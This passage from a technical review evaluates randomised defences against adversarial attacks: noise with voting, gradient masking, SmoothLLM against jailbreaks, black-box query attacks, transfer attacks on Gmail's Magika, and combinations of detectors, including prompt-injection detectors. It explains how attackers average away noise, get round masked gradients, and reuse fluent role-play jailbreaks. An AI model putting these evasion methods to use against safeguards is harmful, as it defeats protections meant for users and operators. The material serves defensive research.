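| Noisy | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column, which Gao and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the middle column divided by the first. The noisy classifier ranks first on robust accuracy but last in the middle column, which counts all inputs.

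The noise raises the classifier's inputs by 1 on average. Inputs from class +1 then centre on 2, far above the threshold, and the classifier gets 92.1% of them right without an attack and 85.6% under attack. Inputs from class −1 centre on the threshold, so the classifier gets only half of them right without an attack and 36.2% under attack. Many of the answers that an attacker could have flipped were already wrong before the attack, so they no longer count as successes for the attack.

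The middle column usually matters most to someone running a filter, because a wrong answer does harm whether or not an attacker caused it. By that measure, adding noise is a mistake in this example.

Gao and colleagues also prove a general trade-off for this kind of example. They call a model invariant to the noise if the noise doesn't change its answers. As the defender retrains the model and adds voting to regain accuracy, the model becomes more invariant, and its robustness, the share of its correct answers that survive the attack, strictly falls. But the proof assumes a stronger attacker, with ε = 1, and in that case each of the four classifiers is right both before and after the attack on exactly 50% of inputs. Robustness is that 50% divided by ordinary accuracy, so it falls only because accuracy rises. The theorem is correct, but it is weaker evidence against retraining than it seems.

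Their experiments on real networks are more damaging. They tested BaRT with up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, taking a vote over 500 runs. Before retraining, the transformations blocked many attacks but also badly reduced accuracy on unattacked images. After retraining, that accuracy rose above 90%, but attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, leaving almost no right answers under attack however success is counted. The pattern with Gaussian noise was similar but less severe.

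### Why the vote cancels the protection

The plain classifier in the one-number example is linear. With two classes, voting doesn't change a linear classifier's answers once the new threshold offsets the noise's average shift. The vote therefore removes both the errors and the apparent protection that the noise introduced.

This is consistent with the smoothing theorem, which guarantees that the vote can't flip within a certain radius. For an input at 0.8, about 79% of the noisy copies vote for +1. Putting that share into the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives a radius of 0.8, which is the distance to the plain classifier's threshold. An input at 0.3 gets 62% of the votes and a radius of 0.3, so an attacker who can move it by 0.5 can flip it. The vote is right with a radius above 0.5 on 69.1% of inputs, the same figure as in the table.

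So the certificate holds, but it also held for the plain classifier. The theorem doesn't prove that the vote is safer than the model without noise, although it may be for real networks. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues write that, apart from randomised smoothing as a tool for certification, they found no evidence that random pre-processing works against a white-box attacker.

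A vote can also lower accuracy, because it amplifies whichever answer the model gives on most of the noisy copies. Suppose there are two classes and the model is right on 60% of the noisy copies of an attacked image. A vote over 50 copies is then right about 90% of the time. If the attacker lowers the model's share of right answers to 40%, the vote is right about 6% of the time, while a single noisy run is right 40% of the time. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) found that, in a noisy network, voting over 50 runs was about eight points more accurate than a single run against weak attacks but less accurate against strong ones.

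### Spoiled gradients

Noise can also make a defence look stronger than it is through gradient masking. A recent case is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan published in 2024. It has three parts:

1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and gives the whole stack to the network at once.
2. It reads off a prediction at several layers of the network, as well as at the end.
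3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest score for each class, so that no single layer can decide the answer.

All this takes one run of the network, far less than a vote over hundreds of copies. It also needs no adversarial training (training a model on attacked images), which takes a lot of computing. The defense seemed to work under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, keeping 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes.

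Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether AutoAttack had been a fair test. They plotted the model's loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, on which gradient descent gets stuck. Fixing the noise or averaging over it made the surface much smoother. They also retrained the last layer so that every input was certain to have a fooling input nearby, and ran the original attack on the retrained model. It found only 60% of these fooling inputs, so its failure to find one in another model doesn't show that none exists.

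They then built a stronger attack in stages, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives the accuracy on 100 test images after each stage.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
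| The same with more steps, more samples and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Much of the damage came from removing CrossMax while preparing the attack. CrossMax spoils the gradients, but an attacker who has the model can make a copy without it, build the image on that easier copy, and then use the image on the real system.

The noise did increase the computation the attack needed. A second version of the attack used 100 steps with 100 noise samples each, or 10,000 gradient computations, and left 16.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Starting with larger changes and shrinking them during the run lowered this to 15.3%. Using ten times as many steps then lowered it to 13.8%, a difference within the margin of error. At 100 gradients a second, 10,000 take under two minutes. The defence still helps a little, since an undefended network would usually end up near zero, but the defended network misclassifies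 more than 80% of the images.

In the first version of this evaluation, Zhang and colleagues wrongly reported that the defence's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change could therefore grow to 160/255, large enough for anybody to see. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures above come from their corrected version. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

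Fort still considers the defence better than its reputation. He measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, using a larger model that reads predictions from all 54 layers. The two results come from different models, so they don't conflict, but even 20% is far below 48%. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house and a short list of classes, most of them called it a road, as the model did. This is a fair point about how researchers count successes, but he gives only two such pictures, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own attacked images had changes with no visible meaning.

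Randomness also makes a defence harder for honest testers to evaluate. Partly for this reason, Lucas and colleagues recommend that defenders avoid it against white-box attackers where they can. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier drawn a similar lesson, that randomness seldom helps a defence unless it has a principled role in the design.

### Noise followed by a filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, try to make noise more effective by filtering it afterwards. They add Gaussian noise to an image and then smooth the image several times with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour and so removes speckle but keeps edges. They train the network on images treated the same way.

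They argue that noise helps if the regions where the model goes wrong are thin threads, because a random push will probably move the image out of one, but fails if the regions are thick blobs. A filter pulls the image back towards ordinary pictures, which helps unless a wrong region comes very close to the original image. Noise and filtering should therefore each work in some cases where the other fails.

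Stalder and colleagues did try adaptive attackers, including an EOT attack. These are their results for a small network on CIFAR-10, again with changes of about 8/255:

| Defence | No attack | PGD-type attack without averaging | EOT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
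| Noise, then heavier filtering | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast adversarial training, no noise | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Without averaging, the best combination looks as good as fast adversarial training, a version of that method that takes less compute, but under EOT it is almost ten points behind. The true figures may be much lower, because this EOT attack used only 100 gradient computations (50 steps with two noise samples each), compared with 10,000 or more in the attacks by Zhang and colleagues.

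The combination looks more promising on top of full adversarial training. It took one large network from 64.4% accuracy under AutoAttack to 70.9% under an EOT version of AutoAttack, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence by leaving out the noise and computing gradients through the filter alone. The combination still helped, but it mostly lost its extra advantage against large changes, which they suspect came from gradient masking. The gain is therefore probably only partly real, and attacks with larger budgets would help to show how much of it is.

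A hundred passes of the filter add only about 0.07% to the computing done by the paper's largest network. For the filter with a million inputs a day and 100 attacks, that is about 7 extra units of computing per attack, compared with 990,000 for a vote over 100 copies. Even a modest gain in robustness could justify this, if the defender can retrain the network without losing accuracy. The small network lost about seven points of accuracy, which would mean 70,000 more mistakes a day.

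### Voting over altered prompts

Language models have a version of this defence too. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. One well-known attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of odd-looking characters that gets the model to comply with a forbidden request when added to it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that inserting random characters amounting to 10% of the string's length cut the attack's success rate below 1%.

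SmoothLLM uses this fragility as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Have the language model answer every copy.
3. Use a classifier to judge which answers are jailbroken.
4. If more than half are, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the safe answers.

If each altered copy gets a safe answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the system returns a safe answer is

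$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,p^{t}(1-p)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and p = 0.8, the vote blocks the attack 99.4% of the time. With p = 0.4 it does so only 37% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy. As with images, the vote helps when most altered copies are safe and hurts otherwise. The attacker can also succeed here by resubmitting, if each try draws fresh noise. Even at 99.4%, the chance that at least one of 100 tries gets through is about 45%.

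Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by calculating p under the assumption that the attack fails if and only if at least k characters of the added string have changed. Real strings don't follow this rule exactly, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces it with a probabilistic one. With ten copies, the defence has to generate ten answers for every prompt, including harmless ones. Robey and colleagues also found a small but noticeable loss of quality on ordinary tasks.

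The evidence on adaptive attackers is thin. Robey and colleagues ran a version of GCG directly against the defended model, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that with ten copies it did no better than strings made for the undefended model. This result is encouraging, but GCG relies on gradients, which random character changes block, so its failure may not mean that other attacks would fail. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tests a successor to SmoothLLM with an adaptive form of PAIR, which needs no gradients because it uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. The attack succeeded between 4% and 40% of the time against one version of the successor, depending on the setting, and between 2% and 22% against another.

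An attacker may not need to adapt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open-weight models behind several defences, including SmoothLLM. The prompts, none of which were designed with SmoothLLM in mind, are fluent English, such as a request to play a character who has no safety rules. They contain no fragile string for the noise to break, and a model can still understand them with a few characters changed. SmoothLLM's random changes even raised the attacks' success rate. The defence makes one kind of attack harder, but an attacker can switch to a kind that needs no gradient computations and takes only the time needed to copy a prompt from the internet.

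## Random noise against an attacker who can only send queries

A white-box attacker can easily average away random noise on their own computer, but a black-box attacker has to send a query for every noisy answer, which can make averaging much harder. Several defences therefore add a little noise to each query, run the model once and return the result. This adds almost no computation and uses far less noise than randomised smoothing.

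*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) calls its version Small Noise Defense and notes that it takes one extra line of code. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) analyses nearly the same method mathematically.

### How noise spoils a comparison

Most black-box attacks compare the model's answers to two similar inputs. The attacker looks at the margin, which is the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. The model is wrong once the margin falls below zero. NES, the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, estimates a gradient from the size of the difference between the two answers. Square Attack, a stronger method, changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that lowers the margin.

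Suppose a change lowers the margin from 0.800 to 0.799. Without noise, the attacker sees a small improvement and keeps the change. Byun and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, less than three of the 255 levels, made the margin vary with a standard deviation of 0.04 on CIFAR-10. The attacker might then see 0.77 before the change and 0.83 after it, and discard a useful change. The comparison would be wrong about 49% of the time. The attacker could average repeated queries, but would need about 12,800 repeats of each to make the difference twice as large as the remaining noise.

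The same noise does much less harm to ordinary users, because most ordinary images are far from the boundary between two classes. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it changed the label of a clean image 2.1% of the time. Attacks that use only labels work close to the boundary, and during those attacks the noise changed the label on about 25% of queries.

### Why the ratio of noise to step matters

Let μ be the size of the attacker's step and ν the standard deviation of the defender's noise. The attacker wants to know f(x + μu) − f(x), where f is the margin and u a random direction. With fresh noise v₁ and v₂ on the two queries, they get

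$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)$$

The effect on the attack depends on the ratio α = ν/μ, for the following reasons:

1. Over short distances f is nearly linear, so the attacker's step changes the answer by an amount proportional to μ.
2. The two noise draws are independent, so the typical difference between them is √2 times as large as one draw. They change the answer by an amount proportional to √2ν.
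3. The attacker divides the result by μ to get a slope. The error from the noise is then about √2α times as large as a typical slope.
4. In the worst case the two parts add up, and the estimate is 1 + √2α times as large as it would be without noise.
5. When gradients are unreliable, the usual bound on the remaining error after Q steps is proportional to the size of the estimates divided by √Q. Keeping the bound the same therefore takes (1 + √2α)² times as many steps.

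This factor equals 2(α + √2/2)², which is how the ratio enters the theorem of Qin and colleagues:

$$\text{expected queries} \le C\left(\alpha+\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^{2}$$

C depends on the number of pixel values, the steepness of f, the allowed change and the precision the attacker wants. The last column of the table gives the chance that a single comparison gives the wrong direction, which is arctan(√2α)/π if f is exactly linear near the image.

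| α | (α + √2/2)² | Relative to no noise | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 30% |
| 5 | 32.6 | 65 | 46% |

The theorem gives an upper bound on the attacker's queries, so when α is 5 an attacker may need far fewer than 65 times as many. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defender would need a lower bound, since an upper bound doesn't show that an attack must take many queries. The theorem also describes how fast the search reaches a point where the margin is nearly flat, and that point may not be an adversarial input.

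### What the noise achieved in tests

The defender chooses ν, but the attacker can lower α by choosing a larger step size μ. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01. Earlier evaluations overestimated how well small noise protects a model because they did not include attacks with larger steps.

Larger steps also make attacks less effective, because the slope over a long distance is a less accurate estimate of the gradient at the starting point. On ImageNet, raising the step size of NES from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. Raising Square Attack's size setting from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries it needed. A defender can therefore gain some protection by using more noise than the attacker's largest useful step.

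More noise also lowers accuracy, so Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on noisy images, which let them raise ν from 0.02 to 0.05. The table gives their ImageNet results. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 and use up to 10,000 queries, and any wrong label counted as a success. Against the noisy models, the researchers used the step size and number of repeated queries that worked best for each attack.

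| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | NES fails | Square Attack fails | Mean queries when Square Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 0% | 77 |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% | 82 |
| Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 71.2% | 42.1% | 14.6% | 1,010 |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 15.9% | 1,109 |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 38.6% | 1,306 |

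An attacker can choose the best available method, so the results for Square Attack matter most. Noise of 0.02 stopped only one attack in ten and hardly changed the number of queries the others needed. Fine-tuning and heavier noise raised the average to about 1,010 queries, but at the commercial price quoted earlier, $2.40 per thousand, the average cost rose from about 18 cents to $2.42. Noise was more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it more than doubled Square Attack's failure rate.

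Byun and colleagues reported much better results. Across six attacks on ImageNet with up to 20,000 queries each, noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%. But those attacks were not designed for a noisy model, and Square Attack was not among them.

The noise lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs in that test from 76.13% to 75.47%. For the filter with a million inputs a day and 100 attacks, the same drop would cause 6,600 more mistakes a day, or 66 per attack.

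### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker who suspects noise can send each query several times and combine the answers. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, using filters that only accept or reject. A filter that was 80% confident an input was legitimate accepted it 80% of the time. This randomness reduced effective attacks by an average of 22.9% over five datasets. An attacker who sent each probe five times and trusted only unanimous acceptances regained 16.7%.

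For image classifiers, the gain from averaging repeated queries depends on the attack. Qin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with noise of 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Sending every query ten times raised the failure rate of NES slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because it left fewer queries for actual steps. With ten times the budget, the failure rate fell to 69.1%. Square Attack gained much more within the original limit. Its failure rate fell from 35.3% to 17.1%, though successful attacks took an average of 328 queries instead of 93. The results for Square Attack don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that averaging has a limited effect.

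Averaging can also help an attacker who sees only labels, if they have enough queries. Byun and colleagues gave HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, the most common of several answers to each query. These are its success rates on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01:

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
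| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

Without the defence, the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time with 10,000 queries. The noise made it much more expensive. At $2.40 per thousand, 200,000 queries cost $480, and the attack still failed on more than half of the images. That many queries would also give the defender a long history in which to notice the attack.

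Byun and colleagues argue that even unlimited averaging wouldn't recover the true answer. Their example is the sum of the squares of all d pixel values. When every pixel is zero, the sum is 0, but its average under noise is dσ², which is about 15 for a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.01.

This is a weak argument. In the example, the noise adds the same 15 at every point, so it cancels out when the attacker compares two inputs. In a real network the error would vary from input to input, but an attacker who wants to fool the noisy model is trying to lower the average over the noise, so they don't need to know how the model would behave without it.

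### One noisy answer or a steady vote

Returning a single noisy answer makes the attacker's search harder but makes retries easier. A vote over many noisy copies resists retries, but it also averages out noise that the attacker would otherwise have to average out themselves. Qin and colleagues give this as a reason not to use a vote. If the system returns scores averaged over 100 copies, the noise in each answer is a tenth as large, so α falls from 5 to 0.5 and the factor in the query bound falls from 65 to 2.9.

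Lucas and colleagues recommend using the same noise pattern every time to defend against retries, but this causes a similar problem. The two queries in a comparison then contain the same noise, so most of its effect cancels out.

The better choice depends on what the attacker needs. If a banned picture only has to get through once, retries are the greater danger, so a steady answer is safer. If the attacker needs an input that works reliably, such as a spam message for thousands of mailboxes, a single noisy answer is more useful to the defender. Either way, the defender can't count on the full benefit of both methods.

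### Noise inside the network

The defender can also add noise to hidden features, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, show that the chance of misleading the attacker then increases with

$$\frac{\nu^{2}}{\mu^{2}}\cdot\frac{\lVert\nabla_{h}f\rVert^{2}}{\lVert\nabla_{x}f\rVert^{2}}$$

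The second fraction compares how sensitive the margin is to the hidden features h and to the input x. It differs between layers, so the defender can look for a layer where noise disturbs the attacker more for the same loss of accuracy. The fraction also tends to grow as the image gets closer to fooling the model.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on ImageNet, using settings that each lowered ordinary accuracy by roughly two points. The table shows the accuracy remaining after Square Attack made up to 10,000 queries per image.

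| Network | No defence | Noise on the input | Noise on hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| VGG19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| DeiT | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| ViT | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |

The gain over input noise is only two to four points here. It was larger for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack rose from 27.1% to 58.4%. To get this gain, the defender has to be able to change the model's internals.

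Averaging weakens this defence too. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 with noise added to its features kept 54.5% accuracy after 1,000 Square Attack queries. When the attacker sent each query ten times within the same budget, accuracy fell to 37.3%, and with 10,000 queries it fell to 21.1%. Input noise did worse, at 13.3%. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it fools the model's average output, so these figures don't cover attackers who simply retry.

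### Misleading scores

A third option is to change only the scores the system reports, without altering the input or the network. The label stays the same, so ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer. A defence called AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers") does this by making the reported margin rise over some stretches where the true margin falls.

Fu and colleagues countered AAA with a small change to Square Attack. The attacker alternates between lowering the reported margin until 23 steps in a row bring no improvement and trying to raise it until progress stops again. On the RegNet-Y network, this cut the accuracy of the stronger version of AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%.

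Their own Dashed Line Defense tries to mislead attackers who go in either direction:

1. Divide the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ, and each interval into narrow strips.
2. In every other strip, report a high value that falls as the true margin falls.
3. In the remaining strips, report a low value that rises as the true margin falls.

If an interval starts at B and the true margin is L, the two values are

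$$L_{\text{high}}=B+h\tau+(1-h)(L-B),\qquad L_{\text{low}}=B+h\tau-h(L-B)$$

With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the defence returns true margins of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 as 0.3, 0.6, 3.9, 3.2 and 2.5. An attacker who reaches 5 sees 0.3, and every further improvement within the interval looks like a setback.

The table compares the defences on 1,000 images that RegNet-Y classifies correctly without an attack. Each attack could send up to 2,500 queries. The annealing attack accepts some changes that look worse to escape local optima.

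| Defence | Standard Square Attack | Alternating directions | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| Noise on the input, ν = 0.02 | 53.8% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| AAA, stronger version | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case accuracy, 66.3%. But the attack behind that figure is weak, since even the undefended network kept 61.5% accuracy against it. A better attack may well do more damage. The figures for input noise are probably too high as well, because none of these attacks averages repeated queries.

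The strips are fixed, so repeating a query always gives the same answer. Fu and colleagues also analyse a version that chooses between the high and low value at random, but they don't recommend it because an attacker can repeat each query until both values have appeared, then minimise the higher one. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when the two values are equally likely. The correct figure is three, because after the first answer it takes two more queries on average to see the other value. Either way, the attacker needs only a few times as many queries.

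An attacker might be able to do something similar against the fixed version by making tiny changes to the image until the margin crosses into the next strip. Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

A defence that changes only the scores has no effect on attackers who ignore them. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a label-only attack called SignFlip reduced a VGG19 network's accuracy to 5.7% with AAA and 6.4% with no defence, but only to 86.0% with input noise. Misleading scores therefore can't force an attacker to use more queries than the best label-only method needs, which may be only a few hundred, as with RayS. Newer papers such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also target attackers who use scores.

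### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker can avoid most of these defences with a transfer attack, which means searching on a substitute model and sending only the finished input to the real system. The noise in the real system's answers then doesn't affect the search. Byun and colleagues don't expect their defence to stop transfer attacks, and on its own it also failed against a hybrid attack that used substitute models to guide its queries.

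*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file and route it to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the wrong scanner would examine it. Google had published the model, so an attacker could compute its gradients and fool it about 90% of the time by changing just ten bytes. The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account after removing its file extension and disguising it from simpler checks.

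They then tested what would happen if Google kept the deployed model private. Changing ten bytes to fool a single substitute, trained in the same way from a different random start, fooled the private model only 35% of the time. Attacks that fooled several substitutes at once fooled the private model much more often. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads helped the defender at first, but attackers who trained many substitutes with different random choices could again succeed more than 90% of the time. Sending a few probe files to narrow down the secret choices reduced the number of substitutes they needed.

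The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. More rounds would hide the input better but badly reduce the model's accuracy. An attacker with 512 substitute models trained on other keys succeeded about 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a second of computing per million files. Because the key stays the same, an attacker learns nothing new by resubmitting a file.

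The system is still vulnerable to an attacker who obtains the key or can carry out a long search using queries. Nasr and colleagues also caution that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, because many file formats allow more than a thousand changes that don't affect how the file works. Training 512 models is a larger burden, although the same models can be reused for any number of files.

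## Adding detectors and combining them

A detector leaves the model unchanged and is meant to reject attacked inputs. Most detectors check each input separately, but some check a user's whole series of queries. Combining detectors has mostly brought small gains, although several mediocre detectors can in theory combine into an excellent one. The gains have been small because attacks that get past one detector tend to get past the others, and an attacker who knows the detectors can search for an input that gets past them all.

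### Four ways to examine an input

The most direct way to detect attacks is to train a second classifier to distinguish attacked inputs from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two detectors of this kind. On handwritten digits, both caught about 98% of new attacks made in the same way as those in their training data. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of ordinary images.

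A statistical test measures how unusual an input is. Kernel density estimation, for example, compares the input's activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. If few training images are close, it flags the input. A similar test for text flags any prompt containing a passage to which a language model assigns a very low probability, such as the strings that GCG produces.

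Other detectors compare the model's outputs on the original input and on a cleaned copy. Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the three outputs differ too much. Cleaning should hardly affect the output for an ordinary image, but it may undo an attack. For the filter with a million inputs and 100 attacks a day, the two extra runs would add 20,000 units of computing per attack.

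A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. Probes need very little extra computation because the model produces those numbers anyway, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ use them as a first check on all traffic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe that gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one 93% of the time. They set its threshold to flag about 1% of general instructions, but it flagged 26% of a safety benchmark's harmless prompts, which resemble its harmful ones. A false alarm rate therefore applies only to the kind of traffic it was measured on.

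### The arithmetic of five detectors

Comparisons of defences for language models keep finding that none is best overall, as *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes, so it is natural to combine several. Suppose a defender has five detectors that each miss 30% of attacks and flag 1% of innocent inputs, and that their errors are independent. If a single alarm is enough to refuse an input, an attack gets through only when all five detectors miss it, and an innocent input gets through only when none of them flags it. The shares of attacks missed and of innocent inputs flagged are then

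$$0.3^{5}\approx 0.24\%,\qquad 1-0.99^{5}\approx 4.9\%$$

If the defender requires at least k alarms, the share of attacks missed is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{5}{i}\,0.7^{i}\,0.3^{5-i}$$

The false alarm rate is 1 minus the same sum with 0.01 in place of 0.7 and 0.99 in place of 0.3. The last two columns apply these rates to the filter.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Innocent inputs flagged | Attacks missed per day | Innocent inputs flagged per day |
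|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 30% | 1% | 30 | 10,000 |
| Any alarm | 0.24% | 4.9% | 0.2 | 49,000 |
| At least two alarms | 3.1% | 0.1% | 3 | 980 |
| Majority (at least three) | 16.3% | 0.001% | 16 | 10 |

Requiring two or three alarms is better on both counts than using one detector. Compared with the two-alarm rule, the any-alarm rule refuses about 17,000 more innocent inputs for each extra attack it stops. It also has to run all five detectors on every input it accepts, whereas a majority rule can stop once three detectors have raised no alarm.

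### Misses that overlap

These results depend heavily on independence. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With 30% each, both detectors miss 9% of attacks if ρ is 0, 19.5% if it is 0.5, and the full 30% if it is 1.

Combining five detectors helps much less if even a minority of attacks get past all of them. Suppose 20% of attacks get past every detector, and each detector independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each detector still misses 30% overall, but the five together miss 20%, about 80 times the 0.24% in the table.

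*WAInjectBench* (2025) measured this with five real detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in a web page, email or other text to hijack an AI system that reads it. The attacks were not designed to evade the detectors.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Innocent texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% |
| Any alarm | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| Majority | 5.9% | 0% |

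Two of the five detectors caught nothing, so a majority vote required the other three to agree. If the detectors had missed attacks independently, the any-alarm rule would have caught about 46%. But most relied on the same clue, an explicit instruction in the text, and they largely failed when the attacker left it out or buried it in other text. Their false alarms hardly overlapped, so the combined false alarm rate was almost exactly the sum of the individual rates. At these rates, switching the filter from the best detector to the any-alarm rule would catch about three more attacks a day and refuse about 16,000 more innocent inputs.

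### One search against every detector

Even if the misses were independent, with a 0.24% miss rate, about one attempt in 410 would get past all five detectors. An attacker with copies of the detectors can make and test that many attempts in private. On the live system, the same search would bring about 410 refusals, which would use up about 41 accounts if each lasts for ten violations.

A white-box attacker can do much better than random attempts. An any-alarm combination amounts to a single detector whose score is the highest of the five, so the attacker can search against it as they would against one detector. Alternatively, they can add a penalty for each detector to the usual objective and look for an altered input x′ that minimises

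$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^{2}+c\,\ell(x')+d\sum_{j}\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

The first term is the size of the change to the original input x. The second measures how far the model is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the third adds up how far each detector's score D_j is above its alarm threshold τ_j. The weights c and d balance the three terms. The attack depends on whether some input near the original produces the wrong answer without setting off any detector, not on the detectors' miss rates on ordinary attacks, which don't appear in the formula.

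### Ten detectors and three ensembles

In 2017, when detectors were a popular alternative to making classifiers robust, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they took from seven recent papers. The table shows the average ℓ₂ size of the change that an attacker with full knowledge needed, for the detectors where they measured it.

| Detector | Images | Change needed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
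| Extra "attacked" class in the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate second classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second classifier on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density estimation | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blurring | Digits | 2.05 | No increase |

The second classifiers were among the least effective, since an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two. Kernel density estimation did best on digits but was useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated attacked images as more typical than the originals 80% of the time. One of the remaining tests relied on the borders of the digit images, which are almost always black. The attacks it was catching had changed the borders, but attacks can succeed without doing so.

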